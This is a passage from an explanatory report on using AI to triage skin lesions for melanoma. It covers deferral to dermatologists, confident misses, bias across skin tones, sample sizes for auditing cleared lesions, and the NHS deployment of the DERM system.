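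The AI found most of the melanomas in the lowest level only because it called 188 of the 240 lesions there melanoma. Its AUC was 0.531, barely above chance. The dermatologists were better at telling melanomas from other lesions, but much less willing to call a lesion melanoma. In Konuk and colleagues' ultrasound study, doctors were also better than the AI at telling the two groups apart in its least certain cases.

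The dermatologists' task also differed from the one they would face after a referral. They named the most likely diagnosis, but they had already decided to remove every lesion, including the melanomas they called something else. A dermatologist can reasonably think a lesion is probably a mole and still want it removed. Of the lesions in the lowest level, 28% were melanomas, and under the costs in the previous section, any lesion that likely to be melanoma should go straight to biopsy. Dermatologists would therefore probably miss far fewer melanomas if asked whether to remove a lesion than if asked whether it is melanoma.

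### Combining two opinions

Of the 653 melanomas in the German study, the AI found 602 and the dermatologists found 479. At least one of the two was right about 623 of the melanomas (95.4%) and 833 of the 918 other lesions (90.7%). The study presents these totals as evidence that the two together could do better than either alone, but they are an upper limit, because reaching both would require knowing which was right every time they disagreed.

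The totals are enough to work out what two simple rules would achieve.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.2% | 67.3% |
| Dermatologist alone | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| Melanoma if either calls it melanoma | 95.4% | 59.4% |
| Melanoma only if both call it melanoma | 70.1% | 90.7% |
| The right one chosen in every disagreement | 95.4% | 90.7% |

The AI and the dermatologists disagreed about 453 lesions, or 29% of the total. When only the AI suspected melanoma, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 22% when only the dermatologist did. Both rates are high enough to justify a biopsy under the costs given earlier. Even among lesions that both called harmless, 5% were melanomas, which supports the decision to remove them all.

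The dermatologists and the AI often missed the same melanomas. The dermatologists recognized 76% of the melanomas that the AI found, but only 21 of the 51 (41%) that it missed. Both missed the other 30, compared with about 14 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

The AI's confidence had little correlation with the dermatologists', however, so dermatologists could also refer their uncertain cases to the AI. If the dermatologists had kept the lesions on which they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the AI had decided the other 571, together they would have found 542 melanomas, 63 more than the dermatologists found alone, with 32 more false alarms. This would make better use of the AI's sensitivity, but it would save no time because a dermatologist would still have to see every lesion.

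### Replacing half the predictions

Ajabani (2025), in *Enhancing skin lesion classification*, tested referral using answers from 69 medical professionals. The study used 150 dermoscopic images with tissue diagnoses, about 30% of them malignant. It ranked the images by the model's score and replaced the predictions for the middle half with the answer of a randomly chosen professional. It repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

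The readers did worse on the middle half than on the rest, which again suggests that some lesions are hard for everyone. But they clearly outperformed the model on the middle half, where its AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.917 on the other images. Replacing the model's predictions on that half with the readers' gave a sensitivity of 78.2% and a false alarm rate of 18.2%. The readers alone had 76.5% and 19.6%, so the combination did slightly better with half as many readings.

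There were only about 45 malignant lesions, so the gain in sensitivity amounts to less than one extra cancer detected. The saving in readers' time is more convincing, although Ajabani chose the model from 16 candidates partly because it scored best on these same images. Rather than diagnosing lesions in the usual way, the readers recorded whether each of three features was present, and the study counted a lesion as malignant if at least two were. They might have done better using their own judgment.

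The AUC fell from 0.822 to 0.772 even though the combination did better than the model at the readers' false alarm rate. This is probably because readers answer yes or no, while the model gives a graded score. A cancer that a reader wrongly calls benign drops to the bottom of the ranking, below lesions the model scored as almost certainly harmless. AUC is therefore a poor way to compare a model with a pathway that includes clinicians' yes-or-no decisions.

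### Learning to defer

An uncertainty rule refers the cases on which the model is weakest, but the clinician may be even less accurate on them. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60% of faint pink lesions and 75% of lesions on the palms and soles, while a dermatologist correctly diagnoses 50% of the pink lesions and 90% of those on the palms and soles. An uncertainty rule would refer the pink lesions first and lower the team's accuracy. Learning to defer would train the model to diagnose the pink lesions itself and refer those on the palms and soles.

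The training data must include both the true diagnosis and the dermatologist's answer for each image. The model incurs the same penalty whether it keeps a case and gets the diagnosis wrong or refers a case that the dermatologist got wrong. The best policy is therefore to refer a case whenever the dermatologist is more likely than the model to be right.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 2017 proposal by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who wanted to improve fairness as well as accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag later found a way to train the diagnosis and the decision to defer together, using a penalty that leads to the best policy given enough data.

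The German results suggest that such a model would have something to learn. On the head and neck, the AI found 88% of melanomas and the dermatologists found 56%. On the palms and soles, the two had nearly equal sensitivity, but the dermatologists correctly cleared 78% of the harmless lesions and the AI only 39%. The data included only 29 lesions on palms and soles, however, so a model trained on it could easily learn a chance pattern.

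The main difficulty is finding enough clinicians' answers. HAM10000 has none, so *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) used a second neural network in place of a clinician. This simulated expert was right on 74% of images. It also received patient information and the "diagnosis type", which in HAM10000 means how doctors confirmed the diagnosis, something a real clinician could not know in advance. The study's new training method estimated the expert's chance of error more accurately than an older method did, and the decision to refer depends on that estimate.

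A clinic with several specialists also has to choose which one receives each case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) simulated a group of experts on HAM10000. One guessed at random, and others were more accurate on a chosen set of diagnoses than on the rest. Their accuracy depended on the diagnosis but not on how difficult the image was, so these simulations share the weakness of Mobiny and colleagues' fixed figure. A real clinic would also have to collect answers from each new dermatologist and update them as people gained experience.

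### What the clinician is told

These simulations assume that clinicians judge a referred case as they would without AI. In practice, they may know that the AI referred the case and may also see the diagnosis it would have given.

AI advice often helps in dermatology. In a prospective study by Winkler and colleagues, which Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues include, dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 91.9% with an AI's assessment, and their specificity rose from 72.1% to 83.7%. The study had only 38 melanomas, so the gain in sensitivity represents about three of them. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that PanDerm improved clinicians' diagnosis of skin cancer on dermoscopic images by 11%.

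But those averages include many cases that the AI got right, and it is unusually likely to be wrong on uncertain ones. Ajabani cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which the least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI advice, but faulty advice misled clinicians at every level of experience. Explaining the advice may not solve this. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 14 dermatologists marked the features that supported each diagnosis in 3,611 images, so that an AI could learn to point them out. The explanations increased clinicians' trust, which helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong.

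Bondi and colleagues used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras to test whether people should see the AI's prediction. Participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 images that the AI had deferred. For each image, they saw the AI's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both, or neither. They were most accurate when they saw only the deferral message.

The prediction did not help partly because the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, which made the AI no better than chance. ADAE also ranked the German lesions on which it was least confident roughly at chance. For lesions like those, there is a good case for withholding the prediction, at least until the dermatologist has recorded an opinion. That case is weaker for a model that still ranks its uncertain cases fairly well.

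Telling clinicians that the AI has declined to predict can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Patients could have any combination of the three. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly assigned group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

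On the conditions where the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw the predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message significantly more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than they had without AI, even though they had all confirmed before starting that a deferral did not indicate whether the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition.

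The clinicians may have taken the lack of a warning as mild reassurance. If dermatologists reacted the same way, they would miss more melanomas among the referred lesions, where their sensitivity already seems to be lowest. The effect might be smaller for a single yes-or-no diagnosis, because the clinicians in this study could still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions. It was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, so it may also fade with experience.

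## Which melanomas does a confident model miss?

A confident model misses melanomas that resemble the harmless lesions in its training images. Some of these tumors look harmless to dermatologists too. Others are harder for the model than for dermatologists, because the image comes from a new camera or shows a pen mark or a skin tone that was rare in training. A rule that refers only uncertain cases never sends these melanomas to a clinician.

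### Why refusal lets these errors through

Suppose a model gives a melanoma and a mole each a 1% probability of being melanoma. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a clinic that sets its entropy threshold low enough to refer the melanoma must also refer the mole and every lesion scored between 1% and 99%. A clinic that kept lowering the threshold to catch such melanomas would eventually refer nearly everyone.

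Better calibration would not eliminate confident misses. Among lesions that a well-calibrated model scores at 1%, one in 100 is a melanoma, and the score can't be used to tell which one. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a confident error a "silent failure" and point out that even a perfectly calibrated model can make many of them. An overconfident model makes more of these errors than its scores imply. Koole and colleagues found that entropy dipped on the images that nearly all their models got wrong.

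### Melanomas that look harmless

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of convolutional neural network on the 2019 ISIC images, holding each image out of training once. All five types misclassified the same 823 images, about 3% of the total. If each network's errors had been random, all five would have misclassified between 0 and 3 images in common.

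Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images, which every network had misclassified, and 80 easy ones that every network had classified correctly. Their majority diagnosis was right for 9 of the 10 melanomas in the easy group, but only 31 of the 58 in the difficult group. They mistook 21 of the difficult melanomas, about a third, for harmless growths (18 for moles and three for other types). They diagnosed the remaining six as squamous cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis, which would at least have led to treatment.

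Wrong labels probably explain little of this. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 270 difficult images, and histopathology had confirmed 245 of those labels. Poor photographs explain some of it, since the dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 as blurred or otherwise low in quality.

The selection of the 823 images depended on errors, not confidence, so the networks may have been unsure about some of them, and a refusal rule would have referred those to a clinician. But the result is discouraging for any safeguard in which a second reader looks at the same photograph. A clinician who examines the patient in person has a better chance of diagnosing the lesion correctly.

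A confident model may miss melanomas with little pigment. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) generated artificial dermoscopy images and increased the pigmentation setting step by step. The melanoma score rose in all 15 networks they had trained on the 2020 ISIC images. Other features changed along with the pigment, so pigment may not be the only cause, but the result suggests that a pale melanoma would tend to score lower.

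*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analyzed how entries to the 2019 ISIC challenge performed on real images. The top 25 algorithms recognized 46% of unpigmented melanomas and 71% of pigmented ones. However, they labeled 27% of the unpigmented ones basal cell carcinoma, which also calls for a biopsy. Adding up the harmless diagnoses shows that the algorithms dismissed pigmented melanomas more often, about 20% of them, compared with about 11% of unpigmented ones.

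### Diseases absent from training

The 2019 challenge is the largest test of how dermoscopy algorithms classify diseases absent from their training data. Sixty-four teams submitted 129 algorithms that used images alone, and Combalia and colleagues scored them on 8,238 test images. Most of the images came from Vienna and Barcelona, with others from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina.

The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organizers collected to better reflect everyday practice. Both hospitals had also supplied training images, so an unfamiliar clinic is not the main explanation for the gap. The median algorithm's score fell from 68% on Vienna images to 49% on Barcelona images of diseases in the training data, then to 42% once other diseases were included, so the harder images lowered it more than the unfamiliar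 diseases did.

On the untrained diseases themselves, though, the algorithms failed almost completely. For comparison, 18 dermatologists gave 2,460 diagnoses on 1,269 of the test images.

| Correct diagnoses | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Untrained diseases | 26% | 6% | 1% |

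The top 25 algorithms were right on 11% of the diseases they had not been trained on, which is what guessing among nine categories would achieve. The winning team's algorithm identified only 1.6%, although the team had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train it to recognize images that fit none of the known categories.

The top 25 models classified 47.1% of these images as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Many of the lesions were pink, as basal cell carcinomas are. Since the untrained category consisted mainly of scars and inflammation, the usual result in a clinic would have been an unnecessary biopsy, not a missed cancer. The risk of missing a melanoma arises when the training set lacks a rare form of melanoma and the closest match is benign.

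A model's confidence gives little warning that a lesion is of a type it was not trained on. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on melanomas and moles, then tested them on actinic and seborrheic keratoses. The main model was about as confident on these as on melanomas. Models trained with an option to abstain did so no more often on the keratoses than on melanomas.

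Bungert and colleagues got an even worse result when they left actinic keratoses and benign keratosis-like lesions out of training and tested on those alone. The average error rate along the risk-coverage curve was 49%, compared with 0.5% on familiar kinds of lesion. The best of nine confidence scores only reduced the 49% to 45.5%, so retaining the most confident cases still left an error rate close to half. The benign lesions in this test had rough surfaces and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training set.

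### New clinics and new photographs

Bungert and colleagues also trained models without any images from one hospital, in New York or Barcelona, and then tested them on that hospital's images. The average error rate along the curve was 0.8%. It was 0.9% when they blurred, brightened or otherwise degraded the images.

Most of the pooled images were benign, which keeps any error rate low, so the individual failures are more informative than those figures. Some malignant lesions from New York were smaller, brighter and rounder than those from elsewhere, and the model confidently classified them as benign. In another case, brightening the photograph was enough to make a malignant lesion look smooth and pale. One confidence score did better than all the others on New York images but fell behind on those from Barcelona, so a clinic can't safely choose a score based on another hospital's results.

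A benchmark may also not show which model will perform well on new patients. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, ran the top three algorithms from the 2020 challenge on both the challenge images and the PROVE-AI images.

| AUC | 2020 test set | PROVE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| First place (ADAE) | 0.949 | 0.850 |
| Second place | 0.949 | 0.819 |
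| Third place | 0.953 | 0.704 |

All the PROVE-AI lesions had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, which explains ADAE's drop but not the third algorithm's much larger one. The third algorithm had scored slightly higher than ADAE on the benchmark, but on the new patients it did no better than a basic network with no special preparation.

A second photograph of the same lesion can change the model's diagnosis. Young and colleagues had repeat pictures of 79 lesions from a Veterans Affairs remote dermatology service. For 24 of them (30%), the model classified one picture as melanoma and another as not melanoma. Rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, made the model misclassify 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

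Refusal can handle many of these reversals. The typical change in melanoma probability was only 0.014, so most of the lesions that switched must have been close to the threshold already. Overconfidence is harder to handle. On the Veterans Affairs images, the model was right 77.2% of the time, although its results on validation images had implied 90.7%. On a set of 100 dermoscopic images, the model's eighth most confident diagnosis was wrong, so a clinic could have refused the 92 least confident diagnoses and still kept that error.

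### Ink, rulers and other marks

Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it, and a network can learn to associate the ink with a diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which surgical markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores and cut its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, causing more false alarms. In the 2019 challenge, pen marks were associated with missed melanomas instead. The top 25 algorithms recognized 53% of melanomas in marked images and 71% in unmarked ones, and they mistook 23% of the marked melanomas for moles, compared with 13% of the unmarked ones. Marked lesions may differ in other ways, but a clinic can't assume that ink will make a model more likely to flag melanoma.

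Koole and colleagues noticed that nearly all the benign images with very low entropy contained a measurement marker that a clinician had placed beside the lesion. The models may have learned to treat the marker as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Clinicians measure lesions that concern them, so a model that did this would be most confident in some of the cases where a doctor was worried. The researchers noticed the pattern by looking at the images, and nobody has measured how often it leads to a missed melanoma.

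The source of an image can have the same effect. On one group of Vienna images in the 2019 test set, the top 25 algorithms correctly identified 99.0% of the moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of diagnoses at each source. The group probably contained very few melanomas, but a model that has learned to classify images like these as moles will do so confidently for every one of them.

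### Skin tone

The ISIC data include too few cancers on dark skin to show whether any model is safe for patients with dark skin. Koole and colleagues' test set had at most about a dozen malignant lesions on skin of types IV to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (darkest). PROVE-AI had 22 lesions on type IV skin, three of them melanomas, and none on types V or VI. ADAE detected all three melanomas, but with only three cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%.

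Larger counts exist, but they rely on software that estimates skin tone from the pixels, because few images are labeled. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of images in the datasets examined for skin type had a label. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) puts 1,407 of 17,728 ISIC images (7.9%) in types V and VI, many times the share that another estimate found in the 2020 and MILK10k sets. These estimates call for caution, partly because the lesion's own color can dominate some of the measurements, as *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) shows.

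Accuracy seems to depend on skin tone. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that models were generally more accurate on skin colors with more training images. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), sensitivity differed by 10 to 26 percentage points among three skin-tone groups, depending on the network. With six groups, the gaps were 20 to 35 points, though smaller groups would produce wider gaps by chance alone.

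There is less evidence on calibration. Dominique and colleagues tested whether ADAE's probabilities were too high or too low for any group of patients, and found miscalibration in both the 2020 and PROVE-AI images. Age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to miscalibration. They found no significant difference in AUC between skin types I and II, and had too few patients to examine darker skin. Koole and colleagues found lower entropy on darker skin, but they attribute this to the near absence of cancers in those images, so it doesn't show that the model is reliable on darker skin.

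Refusal can widen the gap between groups. In this invented example, a model refuses a fifth of the lesions in each of two groups.

| | Well-represented group | Under-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors before refusal | 100 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| Lesions refused | 200 | 20 |
| Errors among them | 76 | 3 |
| Errors on retained cases | 24 of 800 (3%) | 17 of 80 (21%) |

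In the first group, the model's wrong diagnoses usually have low confidence, so refusing low-confidence cases removes most of the errors. In the second, under-represented group, the model often makes wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and refusal mainly removes correct ones. Refusal lowers the overall error rate from 10.9% to 4.7% but leaves the under-represented group slightly worse off.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) demonstrated this effect and found that refusal worked well for models that were already equally accurate across groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so the model may also refuse their cases more often. Those patients would then depend more on clinicians' accuracy. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points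 out that existing benchmarks cover either fairness or referral, but not both.

### Detectors, photo checks and fixed referral categories

A separate detector of unfamiliar images could refer cases that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 such detectors with networks trained on ISIC images that had no ink, rulers or color charts. The best detectors identified images containing color charts with an AUC above 0.95. When images contained ink of a different color from the lesion, no detector had an AUC above 0.75, even with the best settings for each.

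Most detectors did better on red ink, which resembles a lesion, than on black, green or purple, although one would expect the strangest-looking ink to be the easiest to detect. Missing these other colors matters because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by nine. Varying the colors during training helped some detectors and harmed others.

Newer scores may do better. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combine the highest class probability with a measure of how typical the image's features are for the predicted class. The combined score matched or beat the probability alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on images that differed from the training data, but these were everyday photographs. Earlier elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors in the careful evaluations that *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information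 Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews, and Bungert and colleagues found the same on medical images. Measuring typicality also gives no basis for flagging a melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole.

Checking the photograph takes less effort, since the remedy is usually to take another. Cino and colleagues built a blur score that, at one setting, rejected 83% of the images dermatologists had flagged as poor and 37% of the good ones. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 photographs were blurred, the check would catch about 42 and cause about 350 unnecessary retakes. A looser setting rejected 61% of the poor images and 26% of the good ones. These rates are rough because the test included only 18 flagged images. Clinics could also routinely take two photographs and refer the patient if the model's answers differ, which would use the inconsistency that Young and colleagues found as a warning.

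With fixed referral categories, a clinic always sends certain lesions to a clinician, however confident the model is. These might include lesions on skin tones with few training images, on the palms and soles, or with ink that can't be removed. The rule covers only known weaknesses, and it helps only if the clinician diagnoses those lesions more accurately than the model. Cino and colleagues note that physicians are also more accurate on the skin types they see most, so a patient with dark skin needs a clinician experienced with dark skin.

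### Auditing confident benign calls

A clinic can find out how often its model confidently misses melanomas by having clinicians examine a random sample of the lesions it clears. If the true miss rate among cleared lesions is *p*, the chance of finding no melanomas in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

Upper bound on the miss rate = 3/*n*

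If the clinic audits 300 cleared lesions and finds no melanomas, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its cleared lesions are melanomas. In the earlier example of 10,000 lesions, where the model cleared 7,000, it could still have missed nearly 70 of the 200 melanomas.

| Audited lesions, no melanomas found | Upper bound on miss rate | Melanomas that could be among 7,000 cleared lesions |
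|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 210 |
| 300 | 1% | 70 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 |

The figure in the first row exceeds the total number of melanomas, so 100 clean audits would prove nothing. After 300, the model could still be missing more than a third of the melanomas. Showing that it misses no more than one in 20 takes about 2,100 clean audits. A model that missed ten melanomas would probably fail that test, because the sample would contain three of them on average. The clinic would then need a larger sample, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if the audit finds one melanoma and 6.3 if it finds two.

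In the German trial of ADAE, pathologists found no melanoma among the roughly 91 lesions that the algorithm called benign at its highest level of confidence. With so few lesions, the upper confidence bound on the share of such lesions that are melanoma is still 3.3%.

The formula also assumes that the auditors recognize every melanoma. If they recognize only a share *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). The dermatologists in Cino and colleagues' study correctly named 53% of the melanomas that all the networks had misclassified. At that rate, 300 audits that found no melanoma would support a bound of 1.9%, and restoring the 1% bound would take about 560. Biopsies would settle the diagnoses, but removing hundreds of ordinary-looking moles for an audit would be hard to justify. Examining the patients in person and photographing the lesions again some months later is a more acceptable compromise.

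A random sample can also include very few of the least-studied patients. If 3% of a clinic's patients have dark skin, 3,000 audits would include about 90 of them, giving an upper bound of 3.3% for that group. The clinic would have to audit 300 cleared lesions on dark skin to lower that bound to 1%. It would also need a new sample after changing its camera or software.

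## What has happened when AI triage was used on patients?

Hospitals in England have used an AI system called DERM to triage patients with suspected skin cancer since at least 2021, and some now let it discharge patients without a dermatologist assessing their lesions. DERM has flagged nearly all the cancers that biopsies later confirmed, though it also flags many harmless lesions. The number of patients with cancer it has discharged is less clear, because discharged patients rarely have a biopsy.

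### From referral to discharge

In 2023/24, over 650,000 people in England joined the National Health Service (NHS) urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. About 120,000 of them waited more than 28 days to learn whether they had cancer. NIHR ARC KSS's government-commissioned *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* reports that only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies, explains that family doctors refer so many people partly because they get little training in dermatology and often have no dermatoscope.

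Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe what happens next at hospitals that use DERM, a product of the London company Skin Analytics. The patient goes to a photography clinic, where a photographer or healthcare assistant records the medical history and takes a dermoscopic image using a smartphone with a lens attached. The same person checks whether DERM may assess the lesion. It may not if the patient is under 18 or has more than three suspicious lesions, or if the lesion is:

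- wider than the lens (about 15 mm)
- ulcerated, previously biopsied, or hidden by hair, a tattoo or a scar
- on the palms, soles or genitals, on a mucous membrane or under a nail.

These patients see a dermatologist regardless of what the software would have predicted, so the exclusions work as fixed referral categories. They cover several known weaknesses of dermoscopy models. But the palms, soles and nails are also where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma, so the exclusions make DERM less useful to them.

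DERM gives each remaining lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease (a very early squamous cell cancer), actinic keratosis, atypical mole or benign. If all of a patient's lesions are labelled benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching the skin. If any lesion gets another label, the case goes to an NHS dermatologist.

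### A label for the most dangerous plausible diagnosis

DERM's referral rule uses a threshold for each disease rather than an uncertainty score. The developers set these thresholds aiming to detect at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, Bowen's disease and actinic keratoses. DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. For example, it labels a probable seborrheic keratosis "melanoma" if the lesion scores just above the melanoma threshold.

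This has nearly the same effect as the low, cost-based threshold described earlier. DERM sends most doubtful lesions to a clinician, because doubt about melanoma is enough to exceed its threshold. It also sends obvious melanomas, since it never orders a biopsy by itself. This is the earlier arrangement in which clinicians decide only the lesions that the model marks for biopsy, so they never see a melanoma that it clears.

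The labels discard the probability, so a dermatologist who reads "melanoma" can't tell whether the lesion barely crossed the threshold or resembles a textbook case.

### What the second reads found

An early version of DERM missed more melanomas than a later one. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the version tested in Birmingham in 2020–21 detected 195 of 227 melanomas (85.9%) and 903 of 1,078 skin cancers of all kinds (83.8%). The version in use from April 2022 to January 2023 detected all 59 melanomas and 189 of 190 skin cancers. A hospital reading figures for DERM therefore needs to know which version produced them.

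Thomas and colleagues followed two later versions of DERM, A and B, at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Their paper is the most detailed published account of DERM in use, but it isn't independent. Its authors include Skin Analytics staff, and the company's *Autonomous AI* lists Thomas as a member of its clinical advisory board.

Whenever DERM cleared a case during this period, a dermatologist working with the company reviewed it within 48 hours and could refer the patient to the hospital's dermatologists.

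| Hospital and version | Cases DERM cleared | Sent on by the second reader | Cancers found among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| West Suffolk, version A | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, version B | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, version B | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |
| Total | 3,344 | 1,317 (39%) | 12 |

The second readers disagreed with DERM in about two in five cases, and the hospital dermatologists then discharged 476 of those 1,317 patients. Finding each cancer took about 110 extra hospital reviews. With version B, 734 extra reviews found no cancers. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read for low-risk lesions.

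For version B, this is good evidence that DERM seldom clears a cancer that a dermatologist could recognize from the photograph. It is weaker evidence about melanomas that look harmless, because the second readers worked from the same smartphone images as DERM, and dermatologists and neural networks tend to miss the same melanomas. Nobody referred the other 2,027 patients onward, so a cancer that both DERM and the second reader missed would not appear in the table.

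Version B of DERM cleared more patients than version A because it correctly labeled between 70% and 73% of benign lesions as benign, up from between 41% and 49%. But the share of lesions it wrongly labeled benign, among those that should have been referred (cancers, precancers and atypical moles), also rose from 6% to 12%. None of the 123 lesions that version B mislabeled this way was a cancer. Some were presumably actinic keratoses, most of which never become cancer.

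### From second reads to discharge by AI alone

Regulators allowed DERM to be used without a second read well before hospitals used it that way. Thomas and colleagues note that the Class IIa certificate DERM received in the UK in June 2022 already made the second read optional. DERM now has a European Class III CE mark, the highest class for a medical device. In March 2025 Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025) announced that it was using DERM to identify harmless lesions without review by its dermatology team, so that patients could go home the same day.

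Two months later NICE recommended DERM for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence, as it explains in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. According to NHS England, NICE's advisory committee had at first recommended only further research, but settled on a "use and learn" approach after a detailed review.

NHS England also recommended that patients receive information and give consent before DERM analyzes their images. It advised hospitals new to DERM to consider starting with a second read and dropping it once staff are confident in how they run the system. It recommended a second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years.

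DERM has assessed few cancers on dark skin. NHS England says DERM has performed about as well in patients with dark skin as in others. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, though, only 94 lesions on the two darkest of the six skin types had a final diagnosis. One was a basal cell carcinoma and none was a melanoma, so those data can't show whether DERM detects melanoma on dark skin. DERM correctly cleared only 39 of 88 benign lesions in this group (44%).

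Guidance has since moved further toward autonomous use. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that NHS England recommended in December 2025 that hospitals already using DERM move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". NICE reviewed its guidance on 17 March 2026, updated the evidence section and left the recommendations unchanged. It has renumbered the document from HTE24 to HTG746.

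The largest expansion began in autumn 2026. In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that DERM is going live for three years in all 18 NHS trusts (the organizations that run hospitals) in South East England, a region of 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts were already using it. By the company's count, DERM had assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers.

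### An independent study in North West England

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed in its first three months at a specialist dermatology department, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist reviewed the images of 519 lesions before any appointment. DERM had found the photograph unsuitable for 208 of these. The other 311 were apparently all lesions that DERM proposed to discharge, because the hospital gave every proposed discharge a second read. The remaining 711 went straight to a clinic appointment with DERM's label attached.

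The accuracy figures cover the 353 lesions that had both a DERM label and a biopsy. The published percentages imply that 148 of these lesions were cancers of some kind.

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers called cancer, of 148 | 141 (95.3%) | 131 (88.5%) |
| Other lesions called not cancer, of 205 | 43 (21%) | 125 (61%) |
| Positive predictive value | 46.5% | 62.1% |
| Exact diagnosis correct, of 318 | 91 (28.6%) | 196 (61.6%) |

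DERM labelled more of the cancers as cancer than the dermatologists did, and the difference is too large to be chance. But Earnshaw and colleagues scored the dermatologists on the first diagnosis they wrote on the biopsy request form, even though they had requested a biopsy of all 148. As in the German study of ADAE, this scoring understates how many cancers the dermatologists would have caught. The dermatologists had also examined the patients in person and could see DERM's label, so they and DERM were not independent readers.

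DERM's specificity was 21%, compared with 70% or more for version B in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Most of the difference is probably due to how the lesions were selected. Dermatologists had found every lesion in the 21% figure suspicious enough to biopsy, whereas most benign lesions in the earlier data were diagnosed by a dermatologist without a biopsy. ADAE's performance fell similarly when the easy lesions were removed.

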